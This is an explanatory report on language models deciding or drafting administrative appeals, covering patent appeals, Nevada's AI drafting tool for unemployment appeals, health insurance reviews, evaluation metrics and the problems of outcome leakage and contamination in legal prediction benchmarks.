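# Automated adjudication of administrative appeals by language models: reliability, oversight and human review

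## What is an administrative appeal, and what would it mean for a language model to decide one?

An administrative appeal is a request for a body outside the ordinary courts to review a decision that has gone against someone. For example, a person might appeal when a patent office rejects their application, a state agency refuses them unemployment benefits, or a health insurer will not pay for their treatment. In this report, a contested rejection is the refusal under appeal, and the reviewing body is whoever decides the appeal, whether a board of judges, a single referee or an outside reviewer.

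Automated adjudication means using software to do some or all of the reviewing body's work. Here the software is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and its tasks can range from predicting an appeal's outcome to writing the ruling. The reviewing body's work is easiest to see in patent appeals, because they are conducted almost entirely in writing and most of the decisions are public.

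### One patent appeal from start to finish

Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) check each application against the law, focusing on the claims, the numbered sentences that define what the patent would cover. An examiner can reject a claim because that kind of thing is not patentable (section 101 of the patent statute), because it is not new (section 102), because it would have been obvious to a specialist (section 103), or because the application does not describe it clearly and fully enough (section 112).

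Guillaume Desjardins and five co-inventors applied for a patent on a way to train a machine learning model on several tasks in turn without the model losing what it had learned on the earlier ones. The examiner found the claims obvious under section 103, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *Post-Grant Patent Updates* (2026).

An applicant can appeal once an examiner has rejected a claim twice or has issued a "final" rejection, which is usually what makes an appeal possible. The applicant files a notice of appeal with a fee and then has two months to file an appeal brief. According to the USPTO's *Appeal filing*, a set of questions and answers for applicants, the brief must summarise the invention, list the claims under appeal and argue why the examiner was wrong. It cannot include new evidence, and by this stage the applicant can do little to change the claims except cancel some of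 them. If the applicant misses the deadline for the brief and the examiner has allowed no claims, the USPTO dismisses the appeal and treats the application as abandoned.

The examiner then writes an answer, usually defending the rejection as it stood. If the examiner adds a new ground, they must label it as new, and the applicant chooses between continuing the appeal and going back to the examiner with amended claims or new evidence. The applicant may file a reply brief within two months and must pay a second fee to forward the appeal. The applicant can also request an oral hearing, though the examiner rarely attends and nobody can introduce evidence there.

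At least three judges of the Patent Trial and Appeal Board (PTAB, or simply the Board) decide the case from the written record, in what a USPTO presentation calls review by a "fresh pair of eyes". Under USPTO's *1213 Decision by Board*, a chapter of the examination manual, their main task is to review the rejection as the examiner presented it, without examining the claims from scratch. Even an applicant who wins outright therefore goes back to the examiner, who may grant the patent or make a new rejection.

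The period from final rejection to reply brief typically lasts nearly a year, according to an older USPTO timing chart. The average wait for the Board's decision was 6.6 months for decisions issued between March and May 2026, down from 13.5 months a year earlier (USPTO, *PTAB Appeal Statistics*, 2026).

In March 2025 the Board agreed with the examiner that the Desjardins claims were obvious. It also added a rejection under section 101 because it viewed the claims as a mathematical algorithm running on generic computer parts. In July it declined to change its decision. Ankenbrand, a senior judge, then reopened the case to review the section 101 rejection, without a request from the applicants, on the existing record and with no further briefs (*Order Convening Appeals Review Panel and Granting Sua Sponte Rehearing*, 2025). On September 26 the review panel overturned that rejection, holding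 that the claims described a real improvement in how the model works. A USPTO notice, *PTAB designates as precedential an Appeals Review Panel decision* (2025), made the ruling binding on later panels.

### The ways an appeal can end

Desjardins shows that an appeal can end in more ways than winning and losing. The patent rules provide for these:

| Outcome | What the Board does | What comes next |
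|---|---|---|
| Uphold (affirm) | Leaves the rejection standing | The applicant can ask for a rehearing, go to court, or pay to continue before the examiner |
| Overturn in part (affirm in part) | Clears at least one claim of every rejection, but not all claims | The other claims stay rejected |
| Overturn (reverse) | Sets the rejection aside | The examiner acts on the application again |
| Remand | Sends the case back for more work | The decision is not final, so no court can review it yet |
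| New ground of rejection | Adds its own reason for refusing a claim | The applicant has two months to amend, bring evidence or ask for a rehearing |

A new ground can accompany any of the first three outcomes. One valid ground is enough to reject a claim, so if an examiner gave two reasons and one was wrong, the rejection can still be upheld.

Between October 2025 and May 2026 the Board decided 3,563 appeals. By the USPTO's count, it upheld 59.9% of the rejections, overturned 31.7% and overturned another 7.8% in part. Remands and dismissals together were well under 1%. The share upheld differed widely between fields. In biotechnology and pharmaceuticals the judges upheld 235 of 321 rejections, or 73%, while in the computing group that handled the Desjardins application they upheld 207 of 391, or 53%. The overall share also changes from month to month. It was 56.2% in September 2025, according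 to USPTO's *Appeal Statistics* (2025), and 61.3% the following May.

### Unemployment and health insurance

Federal law requires every state to offer a hearing before an impartial tribunal to anyone whose unemployment claim it denies, and all but a few states provide a second stage of appeal before a case reaches the courts, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Appeals*. In Nevada, a referee hears the claimant and the employer, then mails both of them a written decision, as Nolo's *How to Appeal an Unemployment Denial in Nevada* explains. The referee must make findings of fact and affirm, modify or reverse the agency's decision, and the losing party has 11 days to appeal to a Board of Review, under the text in Justia's *2021 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2021). Another section of the same chapter on Justia allows the tribunal to consider every issue affecting the claimant's right to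 benefits in the period, including issues that the appeal did not raise, which gives the referee a broader scope than a patent judge has. The outcome may depend largely on whose account of a dismissal the referee believes. Employers can also appeal, and a reversal they win can take benefits away from a worker, which matters when interpreting the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Appeals Reversal Rates*.

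A patient denied health insurance coverage can appeal first to the insurer and then, in most types of plan, to an independent third party. *Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (Gartner, 2025) calls these internal and external appeals. The outside reviewers rely on charts, notes, diagnoses and the insurer's rationale, and unlike a patent panel they can ask for more information about the facts. The governing rules differ by state, type of insurance and contract, so the same treatment for the same illness might be covered for one patient and not for another. Some kinds of denial are usually overturned, almost whatever the details of the case. Gartner reports that in California's state-regulated commercial plans, outside reviewers overturned more than 80% of appealed denials of Harvoni, a hepatitis C drug.

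### What a language model does with a case file

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. To use one on an appeal, someone gives it the text of the case file and an instruction, and the model produces its answer a word or part of a word at a time. The answer may be a single label such as "affirmed" or several pages of reasons. The model uses that input, what it learned in training, and any statutes or earlier cases that the surrounding software retrieves. If the input is a hearing transcript, the model receives a witness's words but not the hesitation in how they were spoken. The model generates any reasons for its result in the same way as the rest of its answer, and they may or may not match the computation that led to the result.

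Most research so far concerns outcome prediction, which means guessing what the reviewing body will decide rather than what it ought to decide. *PILOT-Bench* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is a large test of this kind built from PTAB appeals. A model receives the applicant's arguments and the examiner's findings, averaging about 300 words each, and picks an outcome from a fixed list. The shorter version of the list has six entries, and the Board's March 2025 decision in Desjardins would fall under "Affirmed with New Ground of Rejection". *PILOT-Bench* leaves out the step in which a judge applies the rule to the facts, because a multiple-choice task cannot capture it.

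That step is most of what people mean by deciding. A predictor can skip it and still score fairly well by using clues that would not count as reasons in a ruling. One such clue is the field of technology. In biotechnology and pharmaceuticals, always guessing "upheld" is right 73% of the time, without considering what the applicant argued.

### Four roles and one error rate

Suppose a model gets 10 appeals in every 100 wrong. How bad that is depends on the job the model has.

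A language model might predict outcomes for the parties. The reviewing body still decides every case itself, so a wrong forecast doesn't change any ruling, but it can change who appeals. Someone may spend time and perhaps a fee on a losing appeal because the model rated it "likely to succeed". If the forecast is "likely to fail", they may drop an appeal that would have succeeded, and nobody will find out. Gartner favours this use and compares it to a rain forecast: it would be foolish to bet one's wellbeing on it, but carrying an umbrella does little harm. The comparison suits encouraging forecasts better than discouraging ones.

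A model might also sort the queue, choosing which appeals go first or which need the most experienced judge. A mistake here can make someone wait longer than they should or give a hard case a hurried reading, but a person still decides every appeal. Sorting becomes more dangerous when it determines which cases a person reviews before the decision takes effect. This is called routing, and if it wrongly exempts a case from review, the appellant gets whatever the software decided.

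In the drafting role the model writes a complete proposed ruling, a draft decision, for a person to sign or change. Nevada has a tool of this type for unemployment appeals, with a referee checking each recommendation, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals*. The number of wrong rulings now depends on two people's worth of work, so to speak, the model's and the referee's. If the model errs in a share *e* of *N* cases, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors, then

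*N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

wrong decisions take effect. With 100 cases and a 10% error rate, a reviewer who catches eight errors in ten lets two through, and one who catches a single error in ten lets through nine. (The formula ignores good drafts that a reviewer makes worse.) People tend to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias, so a signature at the bottom of the page says little about the size of *c*.

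When a model decides alone, there is no reviewer, so *c* is zero and all ten errors take effect. They are silent errors if nothing signals that a person should look. They can be corrected only through a further appeal, which depends on the losing party noticing the mistake and acting in time, within 11 days under the Nevada rules.

### How to score a model

The error rate can be misleading. If a reviewing body upheld the original decision in 60 of 100 hypothetical appeals and overturned it in 40, a model that printed "upheld" every time without using the file would have an error rate of 40%.

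Its accuracy, the share of all cases it gets right, is 60%. This is also the majority baseline, the accuracy of always predicting the most common outcome. A real model's accuracy shows skill only if it is higher than this baseline, which depends on the mix of cases. For recent patent appeals, the baseline is about 60% overall but 73% in biotechnology and pharmaceuticals.

Precision and recall are calculated separately for each outcome. Precision for "upheld" is the share of cases the model labelled "upheld" that really were upheld, which is 60 out of 100, or 0.60. Recall is the share of cases that really were upheld that the model labelled "upheld", which is 60 out of 60, or 1.00. For "overturned", recall is 0 out of 40. Precision is undefined because the model never used that label, but researchers usually count it as zero.

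The F1 score is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is low if either one is low. The model that always predicts "upheld" gets 0.75 for upheld cases and 0 for overturned ones. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each outcome, here 0.375, so a rare outcome counts as much as a common one.

A second model given the same 100 appeals might find 30 of the 40 overturned cases but also wrongly mark 30 of the 60 upheld ones as overturned.

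| | Always "upheld" | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Precision and recall, upheld | 0.60 and 1.00 | 0.75 and 0.50 |
| Precision and recall, overturned | 0 and 0 | 0.50 and 0.75 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.375 | 0.60 |

Macro-F1 also depends on the number of possible outcomes. If the 40 overturned cases were split among five labels, the always-"upheld" model would still have 60% accuracy, but its macro-F1 would drop to 0.125.

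Jang and colleagues use three more measures. Weighted-F1 averages the F1 scores for each outcome, weighted by how common the outcome is, and gives the always-"upheld" model 0.45. Micro-F1 pools all the labels before computing a single score, and equals accuracy when each case has exactly one answer. Exact match applies when a case can have several labels, such as the legal grounds in dispute, and counts a case as correct only if the whole set is correct.

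Both invented models make 40 mistakes, but the second is far more useful for sorting a queue. It brings forward 30 of the 40 appeals that the reviewing body thinks should succeed, along with 30 false alarms that a person can dismiss. If it decided appeals alone, it would wrongly set aside 30 rejections and turn down 10 appeals that should have succeeded. The always-"upheld" model would turn down all 40 of the appeals that should have succeeded.

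## Are agencies already using such systems?

Nevada has a tool that drafts rulings on unemployment appeals, but it is unclear whether referees have begun using it on real cases. The tool belongs to the state's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation (DETR), which decides unemployment claims and also employs the referees who hear the appeals. State officials described the tool as a working system in 2025. But in March 2026, DETR was still weeks away from launching it, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*.

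### How the Nevada tool works

An appeal still begins with a hearing before a referee by video call. Software transcribes the hearing, and the transcript and case documents go to a language model on Google's servers.

Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, published in September 2024, describes DETR's plan to use Vertex AI Studio, a Google service for adapting existing models, rather than train its own model. The system would use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database, here one of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals, and adds what it finds to the model's input. The model would then recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim and supply an analysis. If the referee agreed, they would sign the document and issue it as the decision. Otherwise they would revise it, and DETR would investigate the discrepancy.

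The referee who checks the draft also attended the hearing. Carl Stanfield, DETR's head of information technology, told Route Fifty that this lets referees check a draft quickly, because they know what they are looking for. That is an advantage over a reviewer who has only the file. But when the parties disagree about what happened, the draft has to adopt one version of events before it can grant or refuse benefits, and the model has only the transcript and documents. The referee then reads the draft's assessment of the witnesses before writing their own.

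DETR also planned a governance committee to look for bias and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact). Stanfield told Gizmodo that the committee would meet weekly while the department adjusted the system and quarterly after launch. If the committee found a fault at a quarterly meeting, Nevada's 11-day deadline for a further appeal would already have passed for most of the people affected.

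When Gizmodo asked, Google had not settled which of its models Nevada would use, and later coverage doesn't name one. The model's identity matters because an accuracy figure from the state's tests may no longer hold if Google or DETR replaces the model tested.

### The contract and the 90% requirement

DETR's talks with Google began with a sales call in 2023. Christopher Sewell, the department's director, hesitated at first and said he had "a couple of sleepless nights" after deciding to go ahead. By June 2024 the department planned to sign a contract in July and start that summer, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. More than 10,000 appeals were then outstanding, about 1,500 of them from the pandemic.

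The contract went before the Nevada Board of Examiners (2024), a panel of the governor, attorney general and secretary of state, at its meeting on August 13. The paperwork describes the purchase as "Google AI" and gives its purpose as streamlining the appeals process. The maximum price was $1,025,750, all federal money. This covered four quarters of development and support at $229,937.50 each, plus $26,500 a quarter for continuing support. DETR bought the service through a reseller, Carahsoft, under an existing statewide contract for cloud services, and did not ask other vendors for quotes. It justified the purchase by saying the appeals division had too few staff to handle both the backlog and new cases.

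The cost has since grown. In March 2026 The Nevada Independent put the total price at $2.6 million, of which the state had spent about $1.1 million.

According to the same report, the contract required the system to make the correct decision, as judged by state workers, in 90% of cases. The state wanted the true rate to be "a bit higher". DETR tested the tool on old appeals, a form of shadow testing, so mistakes could not affect anyone.

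It is hard to know what passing this test would show. The published accounts do not specify whether a decision with the right result but the wrong reasons counted as correct, or whether the state workers knew how the original referee had ruled. They also omit how often each outcome occurred, so an outsider cannot compare the 90% with the accuracy of always choosing the most common outcome.

The number of test cases matters too. DETR had run "dozens" of tests by the time it agreed to the contract, according to Gizmodo. If a tool got 45 of 50 test appeals right, it would meet the 90% requirement exactly, but its long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 79% to 96%. At the lower end, roughly one draft in five would be wrong.

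### Two faults and a long delay

In testing, the tool sometimes referred to the wrong Nevada law and did not gather information from all the documents in an appeal. Sewell told The Nevada Independent that DETR had fixed both problems.

A referee can find a wrong citation by looking up the statute. A missed document is harder to spot because the draft may read well without it, so the referee has to remember the document and notice that the reasoning ignores it. Either error could change who receives benefits. In a dispute over why someone left a job, for example, the missed document might be the main evidence, such as an employer's warning letter or a doctor's note.

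Retrieval reduces the risk of wrong citations but does not remove it. Gizmodo cites a study by Yale and Stanford researchers in which commercial legal research tools using the same technique gave incorrect or misleading answers to 17% to 33% of questions. Those were 2024 products answering research questions, and models have improved greatly since, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a current model would misstate Nevada unemployment law. They do show why an agency should measure its own system's error rate instead of assuming that a database of statutes will keep the model accurate.

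The system was delayed mainly because it was less accurate than the state wanted. Sewell said in March 2026 that teaching it to make accurate rulings was "taking a lot longer than we thought". DETR had also planned to use AI for invoicing but dropped that project because the benefits fell short of expectations. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent by human resources consultant Bryan Driscoll, treats the cancellation as a warning sign. It can just as well be read in the department's favour, because DETR abandoned one tool that did not work well enough and held back another for well over a year.

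### Is the tool live?

The public accounts contradict each other. In May 2025 Route Fifty described the tool in the present tense, and Stanfield said that work which used to take a referee hours "now takes five minutes". *Transforming Public Service*, the Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's entry for a 2025 award from the national association of state chief information officers, makes similar claims, reporting "early results" that include faster decisions and greater consistency between cases. But ten months after the Route Fifty interview, the department told The Nevada Independent that the rollout was still to come.

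The officials may have been describing tests or a limited trial as if the tool were in general use. Driscoll later wrote in a column that DETR "has rolled out" the tool, but gave no launch date and no evidence beyond the newspaper's earlier reporting. None of these accounts includes the number of appeals decided with the tool's help, the share of drafts that referees changed, or a measured accuracy rate.

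In May 2025, Timothy Galluzi, the state's chief information officer, gave a much higher accuracy figure, 99.99%, for an AI tool at DETR, according to StateScoop's *Nevada is using AI to prescreen unemployment claims*. The article describes a tool that prescreens claims before two senior analysts make the final decision on each one. Galluzi may have meant a separate system for first claims, or the reporter may have been describing the appeals tool in different words.

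The 99.99% accuracy figure is not credible for appeals. To be 95% confident that a system errs no more than once in 10,000 cases, the state would have to check about 30,000 decisions and find no mistakes. That might be possible with first claims, since Nevada normally receives about 20,000 claims a week, according to Route Fifty. But 30,000 decisions is about three times the entire appeals backlog of June 2024. DETR also kept postponing the launch because the tool was not accurate enough, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 99.99%.

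The award entry gives no case counts or error rates, and its results table lists consistency and equity as "Significantly Improved" without a measurement. It cites Department of Justice timeliness benchmarks as outside proof of success, but the federal agency that oversees state unemployment appeals is the Department of Labor. Even if DETR met a timeliness standard, that would not show that its decisions were right or that the tool made them faster.

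The backlog is also weak evidence for the tool. When Sewell took over the agency in 2023, more than 40,000 appeals were waiting. By September 2024, months before the tool launched, the number was below 5,000, according to Gizmodo. Route Fifty's article credits the AI initiative for the state having "pretty much caught up" by May 2025, but Nevada had cleared at least seven-eighths of the backlog before the launch. This also weakens the original case for buying the system, which was that the agency had too few staff to deal with the backlog.

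### How much time would it save?

Officials have given different figures at different times. The table compares the department's June 2024 estimates, first reported by The Nevada Independent, with those it gave to Route Fifty in May 2025 and to The Nevada Independent in March 2026.

| Date | Writing a decision without the tool | The tool's draft | The referee's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Three hours on average | Up to five minutes | Not counted |
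| May 2025 | 15 minutes to a day | Two minutes | Three to five minutes |
| March 2026 | 10 minutes to several hours | Five minutes | 10 to 30 minutes |

The estimate for checking a draft rose from a few minutes to as much as half an hour. Senator Skip Daly, a Democrat from Sparks, doubted that the tool would save much if people still had to review its work. He is right about the simplest appeals, because a referee who could write the decision in 10 minutes saves no time if the check takes at least that long. But when a decision would have taken three hours to write, even a half-hour check would save two and a half hours. If three hours really is the average, the overall saving would be large.

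The department's broader claims are harder to interpret. It says in its award entry that decisions which used to take days or weeks are now ready for final review in minutes, and equates this with a reduction of "up to 75%". Going from days to minutes would be a much larger reduction, so the two statements cannot describe the same thing. Route Fifty's "four times faster" matches the 75% figure, but Stanfield's example in that article, a drop from hours to five minutes, would be a far bigger change.

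None of these figures measures how long a claimant waits. The tool does not shorten the wait for a hearing or the hearing itself, which Stanfield said can last up to five hours. Nevada referees then have 30 days to issue a written decision. Faster drafting could shorten that stage, but the state has not published waiting times with and without the tool.

### What critics object to

Appeals can go through the system without the claimant's consent. Driscoll says claimants cannot opt out and that it is unclear whether anyone will tell them the system is being used. Senator Dina Neal, a Democrat from North Las Vegas, told The Nevada Independent that the state was contracting away citizens' rights "without their consent, without their knowledge". Neal sponsored a bill in 2025 to increase state oversight of AI, which failed, and plans to bring one back in the 2027 session.

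Neal is also wary of giving Google access to government data. Appeal files can contain Social Security numbers, tax records, and health or family details. DETR says the contract denies Google access to personally identifiable information and bars it from using the data for other purposes. The data is to stay in the continental United States, and the state will control the encryption keys. Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, reviewed the contract and security documents and concluded that the platform itself is secure. Son was more worried about how the department would use it, because reviewers might trust the drafts too much and the model could still be biased or make things up.

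Several critics share the worry about trust. Morgan Shah of Nevada Legal Services, which represents claimants, told Gizmodo that the promised savings would appear only if the review was "very cursory". Michele Evermore, a former deputy director at the US Department of Labor, saw a danger in giving referees a finished recommendation while pressing them to clear a backlog. Daly expected people to gradually grow used to the tool and then comfortable with it. The union for state workers, Local 4041 of the American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees, objected to any use of AI that replaces its members' judgment. Nevada has released no data that could test these predictions about how referees will behave.

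A mistake the referee misses may also be hard to correct. Elizabeth Carmona, a senior attorney at Nevada Legal Services, pointed out that a district court cannot substitute its own view of the facts for the referee's. If a model's draft includes an invented fact and the referee signs the decision, a court may be unable to overturn it. Matthew Dahl, a co-author of the Yale and Stanford study, noted that once a person has edited a model's draft, officials may struggle to trace an error. DETR could make this easier by keeping the original draft, the passages the software retrieved and a record of the referee's changes, but it is unclear from the published descriptions whether it will.

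The argument for the tool is that delays also harm claimants. During the pandemic, people who waited months for a decision fell behind on housing, car and credit card payments. Amy Perez, who worked on modernising unemployment systems in Colorado and at the US Department of Labor, thought the Nevada project could be worthwhile if claimants were paid sooner and referees had enough time to check the drafts properly. She said such a tool should be used only if it was "as good as or better than a human". The 90% requirement doesn't show whether the tool meets that standard, because it measures how often state workers agree with the tool, not how often they would agree with a referee working alone. DETR could test this by asking reviewers to assess a mixture of old rulings and new drafts without telling them which was which.

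A five-page state policy from 2024 sets general rules for agencies' use of AI. It requires fairness, privacy and transparency, and prohibits agencies from adopting more lenient policies. The Governor's Technology Office, which published the policy, mainly sets standards and is not involved in the daily running of projects such as DETR's. That leaves the department to judge the accuracy of a tool that it bought and has promoted as a national model.

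### Where other bodies draw the line

Canada's Veterans Review and Appeal Board is an independent tribunal that hears appeals from veterans, members of the armed forces and the federal police, and their families. Its members and staff may use government-approved AI tools to find documents, write summaries, do research and make text clearer, but they must check whatever the tools produce. AI may not decide a case or generate the reasoning that determines the outcome.

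Nevada would also say that AI does not decide its appeals, since a referee signs every ruling. The Canadian rule is stricter because it requires a board member to do the reasoning as well as sign the decision. A member could not ask a model for a complete draft decision and adopt its analysis, even after reading it carefully.

The line is less clear in practice. A summary that leaves out a medical report can change a result as surely as a draft ruling that ignores it, which was one of the faults DETR found in its own tool. Editing for readability can also change what a passage means. The board's public statement doesn't explain how the board checks that members follow the rule, or how often they use these tools.

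Other government systems work at an earlier stage. The US Department of Veterans Affairs uses automated support in handling initial claims for benefits. The Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, testified on the subject in 2026. Mistakes at this stage can still harm veterans, but those who lose can appeal. There are fewer chances to correct an error when a model drafts the ruling on the appeal itself.

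The Social Security Administration has used software called Insight at the appeal stage. The program, which predates today's language models, scanned disability decisions that people had drafted and flagged possible mistakes for them to check. In Nevada's design, the software instead writes the decision and a person checks it for mistakes.

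## What does the model read, and how is the answer kept out of it?

Researchers usually test models on appeals that have already ended, because they need real outcomes to compare with the predictions. The easiest source is the published decision, but it typically gives each side's position, the legal reasoning and the outcome, so a model that receives the whole document can find the outcome instead of predicting it. Researchers call it leakage when text in the model's input gives away the decision.

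Deleting the last line of the document isn't enough to hide the result. A sentence such as "the examiner has not explained why a specialist would combine these inventions" implies the result and could appear anywhere in the document.

Documents the parties filed before the decision would be a better source, but outsiders often cannot get them. Medical records and unemployment files are private. Patent briefs are public once the USPTO has published the application, but collecting thousands of them takes more work than downloading decisions. *PILOT-Bench* and Gartner's health insurance dataset both start from text written after the decision and try to remove the answer from it.

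### Sorting a patent decision sentence by sentence

Jang and colleagues began with 25,829 Board decisions. They dropped decisions from before 2006, scans without a standard cover page, duplicates and separate opinions by individual judges. OpenAI's o3 model then located the statement of the case and the analysis in each decision. The team excluded decisions without these sections, such as dismissals after an applicant abandoned the application or went back to the examiner. The test cases were the 15,482 remaining decisions that the team could match to the text of a patent application.

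Next, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro put each sentence of the two sections into one of four categories. For an invented decision about a battery, the sorting might look like this:

| Sentence | Category | Does the tested model receive it? |
|---|---|---|
| The application describes a battery with a ceramic separator. | Fact | No |
| The examiner finds the same separator in an earlier patent. | Examiner's finding | Yes |
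| The applicant argues that the earlier separator is plastic. | Appellant's argument | Yes |
| We agree that the earlier patent shows no ceramic separator. | Board opinion | No |

The input leaves out the facts as well as the opinion, although most of the facts would not reveal the answer. A model may therefore have to evaluate an argument about a device that its input never describes. One variation added the patent's claims, which more than doubled the average length of the input.

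The paper understates how much text the split removes. It reports that taking out the Board's opinion shortens the average decision by about a quarter, from 1,864 words to 1,409. But the word counts for the separate categories add up to 1,409 only if they include the opinion, which is about 820 words long. The two sides' positions come to about 590 words, less than a third of the original decision. Gemini found no argument from the applicant in about 600 of some 18,000 decisions.

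### Extracting what a patient already knew

Gartner used three public databases of outside reviews, one from New York and two from California. Each entry is a short description that often mixes the patient's situation, the reviewer's reasoning and the result. The format varies too much, even within one database, for a simple rule to separate them, such as cutting everything after a certain keyword.

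Gartner therefore annotated 1,000 descriptions by hand, a third from each database, highlighting everything that a patient or caseworker could reasonably have known when they filed the appeal. The guidelines required annotators to leave out anything doubtful.

One description concerns a 17-month-old boy with breathing problems and episodes of an abnormally fast heartbeat. His parents wanted the insurer to pay for Synagis, a drug that helps prevent serious illness from respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The first sentence, which stays, gives the boy's condition and his parents' request. The second reports the reviewing physician's finding that RSV infection has been associated with fast heart rhythms that can be dangerous in infants like this one. The third states that the denial should be overturned.

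Both of the later sentences have to be removed. The second supplies the medical link that justifies the drug, so a reader could guess the result from it even though it never mentions the insurer's refusal. The model then has the request and the reasons the child was vulnerable, but not the insurer's reason for refusing or the terms of the policy.

Gartner then used the 1,000 examples to train DistilBERT, a small language model, to make the same selection, and applied it to all 73,987 descriptions. A second DistilBERT model classified the extracted text as sufficient or insufficient for an informed guess. Text that lacked either the medical problem or the treatment counted as insufficient. One such text mentions only that an enrollee had requested Octagam, an antibody treatment.

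On examples held back from training, the extractor had a precision of 92.2% and a recall of 89.8%, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). About 8% of what it kept should have been removed, and it removed about 10% of the background it should have kept. In a 50-word summary, 8% is four words, which could be a harmless date or "treatment was medically necessary". The errors could be spread across many summaries or concentrated in a few, so these figures don't show how many of the 73,987 summaries leak the answer.

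At least one extract hints at the outcome. A 62-year-old woman wanted her insurer to pay for residential alcohol treatment, and the extractor kept a statement that she had received "clinically appropriate care". That is the opinion of the reviewer, who overturned the denial. Gartner points out this fault and planned to have several professionals annotate the same 3,000 cases to see how far they agree. Until someone does that, the 92.2% measures only how well the extractor reproduces one set of markings, and other careful readers might have marked different passages.

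### The text that remains

Even with a perfect split, the text that *PILOT-Bench* labels as the applicant's arguments would still be the Board's account of them, which the judges wrote when they knew how they were going to rule. The Board has to deal with every argument to uphold a rejection, but if one argument is enough to overturn it, the Board may describe that one in detail and skip the rest. A model could use that difference to predict the outcome without understanding the dispute.

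The split is probably not perfect either. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that no person checked it. A sentence like "the applicant argues that the separator is plastic but cites no evidence" belongs in two categories, and if it is placed among the arguments, the tested models can read the Board's view. Gemini 2.5 Pro also had access to the Board's reasoning while it sorted the sentences, and it was later one of the nine models tested.

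Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, measured this kind of leakage at the UK Employment Tribunal, which decides disputes between workers and employers. Their models received summaries a language model had written from finished judgments, under instructions designed to exclude the outcome. Law PhD students specialising in employment law read the input for 1,128 claims. At least one of the two readers found a giveaway in 289 of them, or 25.6%. Nearly all the classifiers the team trained scored higher on those claims than on the others.

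The team also had a language model search for phrases that might give away the answer among the 5,000 three-word phrases that the best simple classifier relied on. The model flagged 200, including "claimant failed to". A classifier trained on only those 200 phrases reached a macro-F1 of 0.56, compared with 0.62 with the full text. Legal specialists working from the same summaries scored about 0.51.

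When the team removed the 200 phrases and trained the classifier again, its score fell only from 0.623 to 0.616. Watson and colleagues conclude that finished judgments still contain useful information once the giveaways are gone. They may be right, but their list of giveaways was too rough to settle the question. In a check of 30 phrases, the language model agreed with a law professor on only 53% of them, so some giveaways probably stayed in the text. Some of the removed phrases may not have given away the outcome. "Unauthorised deduction from", for example, is part of the name of a type of claim, which the worker would know from the start.

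These results show that an instruction to leave out the outcome can fail in a quarter of cases. The results don't transfer directly to patents or health insurance, and neither *PILOT-Bench* nor Gartner's dataset includes a comparable count of failures.

Leakage inflates scores, but a model can also score too low because it lacks information. *PILOT-Bench* gives each side about 300 words, far fewer than a real brief contains, and a strong model might do better with the whole brief. A similar problem arose in earlier work on the European Court of Human Rights. In *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications*, Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues (2021) trained models on documents from before the judgment, and performance was lower than with text from the judgments themselves. Watson and colleagues point out that the earlier documents contained less leakage but may also have lacked facts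 that mattered to the court, and either could explain the drop.

### Forecasting or classifying after the fact?

Masha Medvedeva and Pauline McBride argued in 2023 that relatively few studies of "legal judgment prediction" predict future judgments. Most work out what a court decided from text that did not exist until it had decided. Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2023), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, divide the research into three tasks, which suit different purposes:

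| Task | What the model receives | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome identification | The whole decision, including the result | Labelling an archive |
| Outcome-based categorisation | The decision with the result taken out | Studying which facts or wording go with which outcome |
| Outcome forecasting | Only material from before the decision | Advising someone whether to appeal |

*JURI SAYS* (Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a working website that forecasts decisions of the European Court of Human Rights. The site bases its predictions on case documents that the court publishes early in the proceedings, often years before it rules, and later shows each prediction beside the real decision.

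By this standard, the task in *PILOT-Bench* is categorisation. Gartner's dataset is harder to classify. Gartner, well aware of the distinction, calls the task forecasting because the extracted passages should contain only what a patient could have known. But the passages come from someone summarising a finished review, who chose which details to include and used correct medical terms throughout. A patient describing their own case might leave out the diagnosis or misspell the drug, and a model that does well on the summaries could do worse on such an account. Patients' own accounts are the input that matters, because Gartner's intended use is helping patients.

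*NyayaRAG* (2025) still takes the facts from finished judgments, using 56,387 from India to "simulate realistic courtroom scenarios", although a judge in a real courtroom often has to decide what the facts are before deciding the case.

### The model may already know the result

Removing the answer from the input doesn't help if the model learned it in training. This problem, known as contamination, is an obvious risk with public decisions. By Jang and colleagues' yearly counts, fewer than 3% of the decisions in *PILOT-Bench* date from 2024 and none are later. *Test of Time* (2025) gives January 2025 as the knowledge cutoff of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the date its training text ends. If the related Gemini 2.5 Pro has the same cutoff, every decision in *PILOT-Bench* is old enough to have been in its training data. The problem is worse for newer models, which generally have later cutoffs.

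A model may not have memorised a decision even if the decision is old enough to be in its training data. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) cites evidence that memorisation increases with the size of the model and with repetition of the text. Most patent appeals attract little attention, although a much-discussed one like Desjardins would be easier to recall. Gartner's small models carry less risk because DistilBERT was trained on Wikipedia and books. The concern is GPT-4o mini, a commercial model that Gartner also tested.

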